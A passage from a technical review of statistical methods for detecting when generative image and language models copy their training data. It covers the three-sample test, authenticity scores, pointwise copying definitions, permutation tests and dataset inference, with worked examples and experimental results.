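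2. Put all n + m distances in one list and rank them, giving the smallest rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated samples and call the total R. Subtract m(m+1)/2, which is the smallest total that m ranks can have. The result, U, is the number of pairs in which the generated sample is farther from the training set than the held-out example.
4. Compare U with its expected value and divide by its standard deviation.

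The formulas are those of the Mann-Whitney test, a standard method from the 1940s for comparing two lists of numbers:

$$U = R - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}, \qquad \mu_U = \frac{mn}{2}, \qquad \sigma_U = \sqrt{\frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}}, \qquad Z_U = \frac{U-\mu_U}{\sigma_U}$$

The null hypothesis is that a generated sample is farther from the training set than a held-out example exactly half the time. A model that matches the true distribution satisfies this hypothesis, provided ties are negligible. Under the null hypothesis, Z_U roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value below −5 has a probability of about three in ten million. A strongly negative value means the samples lie too close to the training set, and a strongly positive one means they lie too far away.

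Suppose four held-out examples lie at distances 4, 5, 6 and 7 from the training set, and four generated samples lie at 1, 2, 3 and 8. The generated samples have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 8, which add up to 14. Subtracting 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 gives U = 4. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the sample at distance 8 is farther away than all four held-out examples and the other three samples are closer than all of them. U has a maximum of 16, an expected value of 8 and a standard deviation of √(16 × 9 / 12), or about 3.46, so Z_U is about −1.15.

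Three of the four samples are closer to the training set than any held-out example, but this is weak evidence of copying. Of the 70 equally likely ways to assign the eight ranks, 12 give a U of 4 or less, so chance alone produces a result this low 17% of the time. The bell curve gives 12% because it is a poor approximation for such small groups. Meehan and colleagues advise using the approximation only when each group has more than 20 points.

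If the pattern stays the same but each group has 40 points, U is 400 out of 1,600 and Z_U is about −3.9. With 4,000 points in each group, Z_U is about −39. Z_U therefore measures the strength of the evidence, and it moves further from zero as the number of examples grows, even when the model copies no more than before. To describe the degree of copying, a researcher can use U divided by mn, which is 0.25 in all three cases and should be 0.5 for a model that fits perfectly. Meehan and colleagues prove that this fraction converges to the true probability as the samples grow.

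The test uses only the order of the distances. If the sample at distance 8 had been at 800, the result would be the same, so a few outliers can't distort it as they would an average. But the test doesn't measure how close the closest samples are. A sample that reproduces a training image exactly counts no more than one that is merely closer than every held-out example.

This makes rare copies hard to detect. If a fraction f of the samples are exact copies and the others match the true distribution, U/mn falls on average from 0.5 to 0.5 − f/2. With 1,000 held-out examples and 500 samples, its standard deviation is about 0.016. Ten copies shift it by 0.01, which is well within chance, and 50 copies by 0.05, about three standard deviations. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, found that in an experiment of this size Z_U needed about 50 copies to detect copying, while a count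 of near-duplicates needed about ten.

### Why the test works region by region

When a model copies in one region and produces poor samples in another, the two faults can cancel out in a single test. Suppose 40% of a model's samples are copies that lie closer to the training set than any held-out example does, and the other 60% are so distorted that each lies farther away than 85% of the held-out examples. Across all pairs of generated and held-out samples, the generated one is farther away 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of the time. This is almost exactly the 50% expected under the null hypothesis, so Z_U is close to zero despite the copying.

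Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data space into regions called cells by running k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k centres, on the training set. They then compute Z_U separately in each cell from the held-out and generated examples that fall there. In the example above, if the copies and the distorted samples were in different cells, Z_U would be strongly negative in the cell with the copies and strongly positive in the cell with the distorted samples.

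To summarise the cells, they average the values and weight each cell by its share of the held-out examples:

$$C_T = \frac{\sum_{\pi} P_n(\pi)\, Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi} P_n(\pi)}$$

Here π is a cell and P_n(π) is the fraction of held-out examples in it. The sum leaves out cells with too few generated samples to measure. The remaining cells are weighted by P_n(π), so a cell doesn't count for more when the model generates many samples in it.

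Because C_T is an average, it can still hide copying. A cell at −5 and an equally large cell at +5 average to a C_T of zero, and the pooled test would also give zero. The improvement over the pooled test comes from the individual cell values, so a C_T near zero is weaker evidence against copying than values near zero in every cell. The number of cells is limited because each needs more than 20 held-out examples. Some later studies, such as *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, skip the cells and use only the version of the test that covers the whole data space.

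### Experiments on points, digits and photographs

Meehan and colleagues first tried their test on the simple model that places a bump of width σ on every training example, because σ controls how much the model copies. They prove that the σ which makes unseen data most likely is the one at which samples and unseen data have equal average squared distances to the training examples, with the nearest examples counting most. A good test should therefore give a value close to zero at this σ, a negative value below it and a positive value above it.

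The data were "moons", two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, with 2,000 training points, 1,000 held-out points and 1,000 generated ones. The researchers varied σ from 0.001 to 10, and the best value was about 0.13. C_T was close to zero at the best σ and changed sharply on either side. The Fréchet distance (FID without the image features) was nearly the same for every σ below the best one, although the smallest values in effect reproduced the training set. Precision and recall, which measure fidelity and diversity separately, did not respond to the copying either, nor did a test that compares how many real and generated points fall in each region. The accuracy of the two-sample nearest-neighbour test fell only slightly as copying increased and varied more between runs.

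They also compared C_T with a three-sample test that uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets are on average. *Real-valued (medical) time series generation with recurrent conditional GANs*, a 2017 paper by Esteban and colleagues, had used this test to look for memorization, and *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) lists it alongside the nearest-neighbour tests. The test did not detect copying at any σ on the moons data. A test therefore needs a held-out set and must use it to judge distances to individual training examples.

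The second dataset was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The test used 50,000 training digits, 10,000 held-out digits and 10,000 generated digits, each represented by 64 numbers from a network trained to compress and rebuild the images. C_T again separated models that copied from models that fitted poorly, but it wrongly marked the model with the best σ as slightly overfitted. C_T went from about −13 to +13 as the models changed from copying to fitting poorly. When the dataset is large, a value that looks extreme can reflect a small shift. For example, in a single region with 10,000 points on each side, a Z_U of −13 would mean that a generated digit was farther from the training set in about 45% of pairs instead of 50%.

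They then trained 20 VAEs on the digits, with codes from 5 to 100 numbers long. C_T was well below zero for the largest models and above zero for the smallest. The models with C_T near zero had the highest likelihood bound on held-out digits. The gap between the bounds on training and held-out digits did not show which models overfitted, perhaps because it only bounds the likelihood. For the VAE that copied in one cell and produced poor samples in another, Z_U was −8.54 in the first and +3.30 in the second. If the two cells held equal shares of the data, the average Z_U would be −2.62.

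The last experiment tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet photographs, on the coffee, soap bubble and schooner classes. Each class had 1,300 training images, 2,000 generated ones and 50 held-out ones. The researchers varied the truncation threshold, a setting that limits how extreme the generator's random input can be. A low threshold gives better-looking images with less variety. C_T stayed below zero until the threshold was almost at its maximum, while the result of the two-sample nearest-neighbour test barely changed.

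This is the weakest of the three experiments. The researchers' rule for using the bell curve requires more than 20 held-out images in each cell, but they had only 50 to divide among three cells, so every class had at least one cell that broke the rule. The copied cells they show had values of −1.46 for coffee and −1.00 for soap bubbles. Chance alone would produce values that low about 7% and 16% of the time, respectively. The values for the cells with poor fit, +1.40 and +0.71, are no more conclusive. For schooners, the samples in the cell with poor fit looked much like those in the copied cell, and the researchers suspect that three cells were too few.

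Generating more images would not have helped much, because the number of held-out images limits the test's precision. With 50 held-out images in a single group, the standard deviation of U divided by mn is 0.041 with 2,000 generated images and would still be 0.041 with a million. Meehan and colleagues name this dependence on held-out images as the main limitation of their test. A low truncation threshold is a separate reason for doubt, because it concentrates samples where the data are densest. Majhi and Bagchi show that concentration alone can make Z_U strongly negative for a model that never saw the training set, and they propose a different null hypothesis.

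### Authenticity

C_T describes a model or a region and does not identify individual copies. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, wanted a score that a hospital could use to remove risky records from a synthetic dataset, so they judge each sample separately. They assume that a model either produces something new, with probability A, or picks a training example and adds a little noise, with probability 1 − A:

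$$P_g = A \cdot P'_g + (1-A)\cdot \delta_{g,\epsilon}$$

The aim is to estimate A, the model's authenticity. P_g is the distribution of the model's output, P′_g is the distribution of its new samples, and δ is the distribution of slightly noisy training examples.

The test finds each sample's nearest training example and measures the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. The sample counts as unauthentic if it is at least as close to the example as that neighbour is. For example, a sample at distance 2 from its nearest training example is unauthentic if that example's nearest neighbour is at distance 3, and authentic if the neighbour is at distance 1.5. The estimate of A is the share of authentic samples. The rule needs no held-out data or threshold, and it adapts to the density of the data. Its null hypothesis is that each sample is a copy, which is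 the reverse of the usual one.

Alaa and colleagues applied the score to synthetic records based on 99,557 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. One of their models, a GAN with a setting that balances accuracy against privacy, had an authenticity of 0.4 at one setting, which they interpreted to mean that 60% of patients might have had personal information exposed. When they discarded the samples that failed the authenticity and fidelity checks, a model trained on the rest predicted deaths slightly better, with its AUC rising from 0.76 to 0.78 (AUC measures ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

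They also scored the 16 entries to a 2020 contest for generating synthetic intensive-care records. The organisers had judged entries by how well predictive models worked after training on the synthetic data. The winning entry, which only added random noise to the real records, did well on fidelity and diversity but was among the least authentic of the 16. The score suits this case because it assumes that copies are noisy training examples, as the winning entry's records were.

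An authenticity of 0.4 is harder to interpret for other models, because new real data do not score 1. A new real record counts as unauthentic exactly when it and some training record are each other's nearest neighbours, which is common among points from the same source. If points are spread evenly, this is true of two-thirds of points on a line and 62% of points on a plane, and the share falls towards one-half as the number of dimensions grows. A perfect model would therefore score between about 0.33 and 0.5 if the data are locally even. Real data are less regular, so a researcher should compare the model's score with the score for held-out examples. Without that comparison, a score of 0.4 does not show that 60% of patients are exposed.

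Duplicates cause the opposite error. If a training record appears twice, its distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. Only an exact copy can be that close, so a copy with any noise counts as authentic.

### A definition of a copied point

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, include two of the researchers who designed the three-sample test. They start from a case where it fails and define copying around single training points instead of regions. Let p be the true distribution and q the model's distribution. A sample x′ is a copy of a training example x if there is a ball B centred on x that meets three conditions:

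$$x' \in B, \qquad q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B), \qquad p(B) \le \gamma$$

The first condition is that the sample lies in the ball. The second is that the model puts at least λ times as much probability there as the true distribution does. The third keeps the ball small by limiting the share of real data it can contain to γ. The user chooses λ and γ, and the experiments used λ = 20 and γ = 1/4,000. Suppose 0.01% of real data would fall within a certain distance of a training image, but 2% of the model's samples do. The model produces images there 200 times too often, so all of those samples count as copies.

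The copying rate is the share of a model's samples that copy a training example. It is 1 for a model that replays its training set and 0 for a model that matches the true distribution. The latter will occasionally produce something very close to a training example, but its copying rate is still 0 because this happens no more often than chance.

The definition also marks some models that don't copy. For example, a model might learn one of 30 equally common kinds of image perfectly and ignore the others. It then produces that kind 30 times as often as it appears in the real data, so every small ball around a training image of that kind meets the second condition with λ = 20. Many of its samples count as copies, although they are no closer to the training images than new real images of the same kind. The three-sample test would not flag this model in a cell that contains only that kind of image.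 A user who wants to separate copying from severe mode collapse therefore needs a λ larger than any plausible over-representation.

### The case the three-sample test misses

To compare the methods, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the moons data with 2,000 training points. They built a model in which some samples are copies of 20 training points with a tiny amount of noise added. The rest are new points from the true distribution with much more noise, which puts them too far from the training set. The researchers ran the three-sample test with different numbers of cells and took the lowest Z_U. The table gives the median P-value over ten runs, where a P-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model is not copying.

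| Method | Perfect model | 10% copied | 20% copied | 30% copied | 40% copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise method | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Three-sample test, 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Three-sample test, 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Three-sample test, 10 cells | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Three-sample test, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

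The pointwise method detected copying at every level. The three-sample test without cells gave a P-value of 1.000 at 10% and 20% copying, because the noisy samples made the model's output look too far from the training set overall. More cells helped, but 20 were not enough to detect 10% or 20% copying, because many noisy samples in a cell can outweigh a single copied point.

The first column shows that the P-values for several cells are too low. With 20 cells, a perfect model got a median of 0.035, although a fair test should give about 0.5. Reporting only the lowest P-value from 20 independent tests gives a median of 0.034 by chance. The standard correction multiplies that lowest value by the number of tests. For 20 cells at 30% copying, this raises the P-value from 0.005 to 0.1, which is no longer convincing, so the three-sample test reliably detected copying only at 40%. The correction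 therefore strengthens the researchers' conclusion.

The comparison favours the newer method because it used 200,000 generated samples, while the three-sample test used only as many as there were training points. However, more samples could not have helped the test without cells at 10% or 20%, because the generated samples were farther from the training set on average. The example is also artificial, since the researchers designed the model so that its two faults would cancel, and the data have only two dimensions.

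### How much real data a guarantee requires

The pointwise method has to estimate how much real data would fall inside a very small ball, and such a ball usually contains only the training example at its centre. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore measure the share of data in a larger ball and scale it down. They assume that, at small scales, the share of data in a ball grows as a fixed power k of its radius, where k is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If k is 2 and a ball of radius 1 contains 10% of the data, a ball of radius 0.1 around the same point should contain about 0.1%. They prove that this scaling holds for data spread smoothly over a curved surface of k dimensions.

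With that estimate, the method finds the largest ball around each training example that meets the conditions for copying. It then draws new samples from the model and reports the share that land in any of these balls. It uses no held-out examples but needs a very large number of generated samples.

The method's guarantee depends on a quantity called p_ε, which is how large a share of the data a ball can contain before the power rule is off by more than a tolerance set by ε. Smooth data have a large p_ε. For data in d dimensions, the number of real examples that guarantees an accurate copying rate is of the order of

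$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2 p_\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta\,\epsilon\, p_\epsilon}$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. "Accurate" means within ε of the true rate, after allowing λ and γ to shift by a factor of 1 + ε. The researchers also prove a lower limit that applies to every possible detector that has only the training set and the model's samples. For some distributions, no detector can be reliable with fewer than about 1/p_ε real examples. Without some assumption about smoothness, the amount of data required has no upper limit.

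Researchers can't use either result to determine whether a particular dataset is large enough, because p_ε is unknown for real data. The researchers regard their guarantee as showing that the method eventually converges. The gap between the two limits is also very wide for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if ε is 0.1 and p_ε is 0.01, the expression before the logarithm in the upper limit is about 31 million, while the lower limit is about 100. The training set has 50,000 images. A small feature space would reduce d, but the guarantee would then cover copying only as measured in that space.

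The definition also relies on distance in data space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a model that applies a colour filter to its training images. Its output is far from every original in pixel space, so its copying rate is zero, although anyone comparing the images would recognise the copies.

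## Do the detectors respond to copying or to something else?

C_T, the score from the three-sample test, and authenticity, the share of samples that pass as new, both change when someone adds copies to otherwise good samples. They also change, sometimes by more, when a model merely produces very typical or very poor images, so a change in either doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied. A 2023 study of 41 published image models showed this problem. A 2026 study of 29 small models explained much of it and proposed a test that avoids most of it.

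### A direct search for copies in 41 models

Stein and colleagues, whose study of human judgments was described earlier, generated 100,000 images from each of their 41 models. Thirteen models were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ (photographs of faces) and eight on LSUN-Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms). To search for pixel-level copies, the team used a variant of the calibrated distance, dividing the distance from a sample to its nearest training image by the average distance from that training image to its 50 nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, they used three neighbours and searched only within the same class.

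On CIFAR-10, the team found clear copies from most of the models. More complex models tended to copy more, and weaker ones such as ResFlow and NVAE copied less. On ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom, they found no conclusive pixel-level copies. They did find reconstructive memorization on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, but in fewer than 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL-2, a large diffusion model for ImageNet. Some flagged samples were no closer to the matched training image than that image's own neighbours, so the team did not publish a total. Each of the 41 models was trained on a single dataset, so the result does not carry over to text-to-image models trained on web collections full of duplicates.

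Each CIFAR-10 model now had a measured memorization ratio. The team used these ratios to check the automatic scores C_T, authenticity, and the share of overfitted Gaussians, a diagnostic that comes with Feature Likelihood Divergence.

### Scores that respond to planted copies

The team first confirmed that the scores respond to copying under ideal conditions. They used a VAE for face photographs that builds each image in 62 layers, from coarse to fine. If the first few layers use the codes of a training photograph and the rest use random codes, the output loosely resembles the photograph, and the resemblance grows as more layers use its codes. They generated 30,000 images at each of eight depths, where depth is the number of layers that use the photograph's codes. C_T was positive at depths below 15 and became steadily more negative beyond that. Authenticity fell from nearly 100% to 20% at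 a depth of 41, where the faces were close reproductions. The share of overfitted Gaussians rose only slightly, even for near-exact reproductions.

Results on medical images are similar. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) replaced between 5% and 45% of a test set of real MRI slices with training slices, slightly altered by noise, small rotations, flips or changes in brightness. C_T and authenticity both responded to the duplicates, but the size of the response depended heavily on the alteration. C_T also started from different levels on brain, knee and spine scans, so a given value has no fixed meaning across datasets.

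In both experiments, the researchers varied the amount of copying and held most other things constant. Published models differ in realism, variety and copying at once, so a score that works in these experiments may rank real models by a property other than copying.

### Replacing the training set with images no model had seen

To test whether the scores respond to copying, Stein and colleagues recomputed them for the 13 CIFAR-10 models with the CIFAR-10 test set in place of the training set. (C_T also needs a held-out set, so for that score they split the test images in two.) The models never saw the test images and could not have copied them, so if a score measures copying, the differences between models should largely disappear after the swap.

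For both C_T and authenticity, the results against the test set closely followed those against the training set. The researchers concluded that some property other than memorization dominates both scores.

This control is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 test set contains near-duplicates of some training images, so a model could in effect copy a few test images. That small overlap is unlikely to explain why the two sets of results agreed so closely. An important strength of the control is that it does not rely on the memorization ratios, which depend on a cut-off the team tuned by hand and can include false alarms from nearly single-coloured images.

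The published scores also suggest that the detectors respond to something other than copying. With DINOv2 features, all 13 CIFAR-10 models had a C_T between +43 and +69, which is usually read as underfitting with no copying. Yet one of them, a diffusion model with a C_T of +48.6, produced the copied images that fill a full-page figure in the paper. Authenticity did no better. The 13 models scored between 77% and 94%, while real test photographs scored 72%, so every model appeared more original than new photographs from the same source.

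An even clearer case is the ImageNet model DiT-XL-2, whose C_T fell from +34.3 with mild classifier-free guidance to −43.3 with strong guidance. This guidance pushes a diffusion model's output harder towards the requested class, and a high value gives more realistic but less varied images. A C_T of −43.3 would normally count as overwhelming evidence of copying, but the team's search had found no conclusive pixel-level copies from any ImageNet model. Strong guidance can in principle bring out memorized images, but the simpler explanation is that it made the samples more typical.

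### The researchers' explanation and advice

Stein and colleagues suspected that C_T mostly reflects mode shrinkage, in which a model covers the right kinds of image but varies too little within each, and that authenticity mostly reflects fidelity. They tested this on points in a plane drawn from a mixture of five Gaussians, with 1,000 training points and 1,000 held-out points. A perfect model had a C_T of −0.23, and a model that replayed its training points had a C_T of −25.26. A third model, which always output the exact centre of one of the five Gaussians, had a C_T of −16.14 even though it copied nothing.

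Authenticity also failed here, ranking a worse model above the perfect one. The perfect model scored 41%, about what geometry predicts for two-dimensional data, while a model whose samples were spread three times too widely scored 67%.

The researchers traced the fault in C_T to its unequal use of the two real datasets. It measures every distance to the training set and uses the held-out set only for comparison. They proposed instead measuring the distance from each real image to its nearest generated sample, then comparing these distances between training and held-out images. On the five Gaussians, the modified score was −0.86 for the model that output only centres and −16.71 for the copier. For DiT-XL-2, strong guidance changed it only from −3.25 to −5.16.

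The modified score still did not track the memorization ratio well across the CIFAR-10 models. A likely reason is that if a model copies a few hundred of the 50,000 training images, the distances for the others don't change, so a statistic based on average ranks changes very little.

The team advised researchers to stop relying on these scores, search directly for copies with the calibrated distance, and report the memorization ratio alongside quality scores computed with DINOv2. They acknowledged that this takes a lot of work. In an appendix they added that no single number of neighbours or cut-off worked across all models and datasets, so the ratio should not be used to compare models. Their advice is therefore useful for checking whether a single model copies.

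### How a model can fail without seeing the training set

Majhi and Bagchi explain why typical samples resemble copies. They accept that the test by Meehan and colleagues correctly detects samples that lie too close to the training set. But they object to concluding that these samples were copied, because a model can produce them without any access to the training images.

Their example uses 200 training points and 200 held-out points drawn from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Three of their models draw 500 points from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of s, without using the training points. A fourth model has the correct spread but copies a fifth of its samples from the training set, adding a little noise.

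| Model | Mean distance to nearest training point (held-out: 2.14) | Z_U | P-value of the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too concentrated (s = 0.7), no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct spread (s = 1), no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too spread out (s = 1.3), no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct spread, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The first model gets a Z_U of −9.8 although it cannot have copied anything. Under a standard normal distribution, a value that low has a probability of about 4 in 10²³. The model that does copy gets only −3.7, so Z_U ranks the two in the wrong order.

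The average squared distance between a sample and a randomly chosen training point is 10 × (1 + s²), which is 14.9 for the concentrated model and 20 for a held-out point. Samples near the centre of the data are closer on average to other images, including ones the model never saw. Majhi and Bagchi prove that Z_U for such a model falls without limit as the sample sizes grow, so collecting more data strengthens the false alarm.

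Meehan and colleagues treated over-representation and copying as separate faults, which is correct for their example of a model that learned only one of two Gaussians. But a model that over-represents the dense middle of a region also produces samples closer to the training points there, and their test cannot distinguish this from copying. Dividing the space into cells helps only if the density is nearly constant within each cell. Stein and colleagues obtained their C_T of −16.14 from a version of the test with three cells.

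*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* tries to guard against such errors by comparing only models with similar Fréchet distances to a held-out set, which prevents poor samples from passing as novel ones. It still treats a Z_U below zero as evidence of memorization, and controlling for quality does not deal with concentration. In the Gaussian example, the Fréchet distance of a model from the data is 10 × (1 − s)², which is 0.9 for both the concentrated and the spread-out model. Their Z_U values, however, are −9.8 and +10.3 respectively.

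Changing the distance can also reverse the sign of Z_U. For one image generator in the same study, Z_U was +8.58 with DINOv2 features and −8.71 with SSCD.

### The permutation test

Stein and colleagues' control replaced the training set with unseen images once and looked at whether the scores changed. Majhi and Bagchi turn a similar idea into a formal test by mixing training and held-out images at random, many times over. The test works as follows:

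1. Take a batch of generated samples G, a set T of m training images and a set H of m held-out images.
2. Choose a statistic S that grows when the samples resemble T more than H. A simple choice is the share of samples whose nearest real image belongs to T.
3. Pool the 2m real images, relabel a random half of them as "training" and the rest as "held-out", and recompute S. Repeat this B times.
4. Count how many relabellings give a value at least as large as the original one.

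The P-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{1 + B}$$

where S is the value for the true labels and S_b is the value for relabelling b. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible P-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

Suppose there are three training images and three held-out ones, and a model produces six samples, two matching each training image. The nearest real image is a training image for 100% of the samples. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six real images to label "training", and only the true choice gives 100%. The P-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

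Concentrating samples near the centre of the data does not affect the result, because such samples are as close to the held-out images as to the training images. Relabelling the real images barely changes the statistic, so the concentrated Gaussian model has a P-value of 0.91.

The null hypothesis is that, given the samples, the labels "training" and "held-out" are interchangeable. If one pool of images was split at random before training, this is true of any model that has learned nothing specific to its training images, even if it has learned what the pool looks like in general. The true labelling is then equivalent to a random one, so the chance that its S lands in the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any kind of generator, and because it needs neither a normal distribution nor a large sample, statisticians call the test exact.

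The argument requires a random split. If the held-out images come from a different camera or a later year, the training and held-out labels are not interchangeable, even for a model that copies nothing.

### False alarms among 29 generators

Even an exact test can give a small P-value for a model that has copied nothing, because the null hypothesis is also false for a model that leans slightly towards its training images. The meaning of a small P-value therefore depends on the statistic. Majhi and Bagchi compared several statistics on models whose copying they could count.

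They trained 16 small diffusion models on between 100 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 13 VAEs and GANs on between 50 and 50,000, and drew 500 samples from each. A sample counted as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. By this rule, 483 of the 500 samples from the diffusion model trained on 100 images were copies. The number fell to 103 with 500 training images and to zero with 2,000.

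Four diffusion models copied in at least a fifth of their samples. Twenty-four generators made almost no copies, at most six for a diffusion model and none for a VAE or GAN. The researchers set aside one borderline model, which made 24 copies after training three times longer than the others on 1,000 images.

Every statistic detected all four copiers. They differed in how many of the other 24 generators they flagged at the 5% level:

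| Statistic | Reference for "no copying" | Flagged, random split | Flagged, CIFAR-10 test images as held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_U | bell curve | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image | relabelling | 7 | 7 |
| Z_U | relabelling | 5 | 5 |
| C_T | relabelling | 4 | 6 |
| Overlap at all distances | relabelling | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap at near-duplicate distances | relabelling | 1 | 0 |
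| Count of near-duplicates | relabelling | 0 | 0 |

Z_U flagged half as many generators when random relabelling replaced the bell curve. The bell curve assumes that Z_U averages zero when nothing is wrong, but under relabelling it averaged −10.8 for the diffusion models trained on 200 images and +14.8 for one GAN. In pixel space, the diffusion models' samples were closer to every real image than real images were to one another, and the GAN's samples were farther away.

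The near-duplicate count is the number of samples within the cut-off of a training image, minus the number within the cut-off of a held-out image. The overlap statistic, which Majhi and Bagchi recommend, uses a small ball around every sample and every training image, and counts the separate regions where the two sets of balls overlap. At a small enough radius, there is one region for each copied training image, however often the model copied it. The statistic sums these counts over all radii below the cut-off and subtracts the same sum for the held-out images. For a model that made 401 copies of 128 different images, a related count at the cut-off was 116.

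The single flag for the overlap statistic is no cause for concern, since a test at the 5% level should flag about one innocent model in 24. The seven flags for the nearest-image share are too many to be chance. Those models did depend on their particular training images, so the flags are not errors in the statistical sense.

### Why the distance cut-off matters

The statistics gave different results for a GAN trained on only 50 images. For 83.6% of its samples, the nearest real image was a training image rather than a held-out one, and the test on this share gave a P-value of 0.011. Yet none of its 500 samples came within the cut-off of a training image, and the overlap statistic restricted to near-duplicate distances was 0.56. The GAN had overfitted, so its samples were generally closer to the training images than to the held-out ones, but it had not reproduced any training image.

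Overfitting of this kind moves many samples slightly closer to training images, whereas copying moves a few samples all the way to one. A statistic based on which real image is nearest picks up the small shifts too, so many of them together can look like copying. Counting only samples within the near-duplicate distance of a training image removes the small shifts and keeps the copies. The definition by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a similar restriction, but it can still flag severe mode collapse.

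The restriction also makes rare copies easier to detect, which is why the near-duplicate count needed far fewer copies than Z_U in the experiment mentioned earlier. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from a diffusion model that was trained on 5,000 images and copied none of them, then replaced some of the samples with slightly noisy copies of training images, doing five runs per setting. The restricted overlap statistic did as well as the near-duplicate count, and both detected the copying in every run with ten copies. With five copies, they succeeded in three to five of the five runs. The nearest-image share did about as badly as Z_U, although both used relabelling.

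Some of this success is built into the design. The rule that decided which models were copiers and the count that detected them both use a quarter of the typical spacing as the cut-off, so their agreement is unsurprising. The planted copies also lay within that cut-off, so the experiment does not show how the test handles a copy that the model has mirrored, shifted or recoloured, which lies far from the original in pixel distance. Varying the cut-off between 0.15 and 0.5 of the spacing for six borderline generators changed the result of the count for three of them and the result of the overlap statistic for two.

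"Essentially nothing" also understates the copying. One of the 24 models produced six apparent copies of six different training images, 1.2% of its samples. The overlap statistic did not detect them (P = 0.68), though it might have with more samples. The 1.2% rate is higher than the 0.93% that Chen, Liu and Xu considered worth fixing in another CIFAR-10 model, although they used a different rule to identify copies.

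The relabelling also limits how small the P-value can get, however many samples are drawn. Suppose a model copies k different training images and nothing else falls within the cut-off. A random relabelling puts all k of them on the "training" side about once in 2ᵏ tries, and every such relabelling gives a count as large as the true one. The P-value therefore cannot fall much below 1/2ᵏ. This is about 6% for four copied images and 3% for five, which fits the mixed results with five planted copies. A model that reproduced one patient's scan a hundred times would get a P-value of about 0.5, because k is 1. Detecting copies of a single image requires a method that examines that image, and Majhi and Bagchi use a separate audit to do this.

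### What if there is no random split?

The permutation test needs the training images and a random split, and an outsider usually has neither. Developers have the training data and can set aside a random portion before training starts. The model then never learns from those images, which matters most when data are scarce.

Developers who don't set aside held-out data before training cannot create it afterwards. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* evaluated Trellis, a 3D generator trained on about 500,000 shapes with no official split. The study drew 100 of those shapes at random, removed them from the reference set and treated them as held-out. This works tolerably for Z_U, which only requires typical distances between real shapes. It would make a permutation test useless, because Trellis had presumably trained on both groups. If the model copied from both equally, its samples would be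 no closer to the shapes labelled "training" than to the others.

An official test set is an imperfect substitute for unused training images as the held-out set. For one model trained on 5,000 images, the nearest-image share gave a P-value of 0.016 with CIFAR-10's test images and 0.77 with unused training images, though some of that difference may be chance. For every model, the near-duplicate count gave the same result with both held-out sets, which suggests that it is less sensitive to small mismatches between the held-out and training images.

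Copying is also harder to detect when the training set is large. Majhi and Bagchi compared each model with at most 2,000 of its training images, to keep the computation manageable. If a model trained on all 50,000 images copies one of them, the original has only a 1 in 25 chance of being in that subset. If 1% of the 500 samples were copies, the test would have on average 0.2 copies to find. Finding no copying in the diffusion model trained on the full data is therefore weak evidence that it does not copy.

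Tests of whether a language model trained on particular texts can raise false alarms when the held-out texts used for comparison are poorly matched. One such test, dataset inference, combines weak signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each text, over a whole collection and compares them with the same signals for texts the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated it and two related methods on 25 language models. When the unseen texts came from the same source as the suspect ones, dataset inference detected training in 12 of the 16 cases where it had occurred and raised no false alarms in the 16 where it had not. When the two sets differed in distribution, as a benchmark's training and test portions can, it raised false alarms. Across all three methods and all settings, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

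A possible workaround is to generate the held-out set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small language model on part of the suspect collection and uses it to write new endings for the rest. Real and generated text differ in style, which could cause false alarms, so the method also trains a classifier on the text alone and counts only the evidence that the audited model adds beyond it. The paper reports that this effectively prevents false alarms. But when Zarzecki and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 documents per collection, it detected none of the 16 cases of training and raised four false alarms. They attribute the failure to the generator having too little text to learn from.

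Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem is one of principle. To show that there is strong evidence that a commercial model trained on their work, someone needs to know how the model would behave if it had not, and nobody can retrain a large model to find out. Held-out data collected afterwards do not solve this, because they differ from the originals in date, topic or style.

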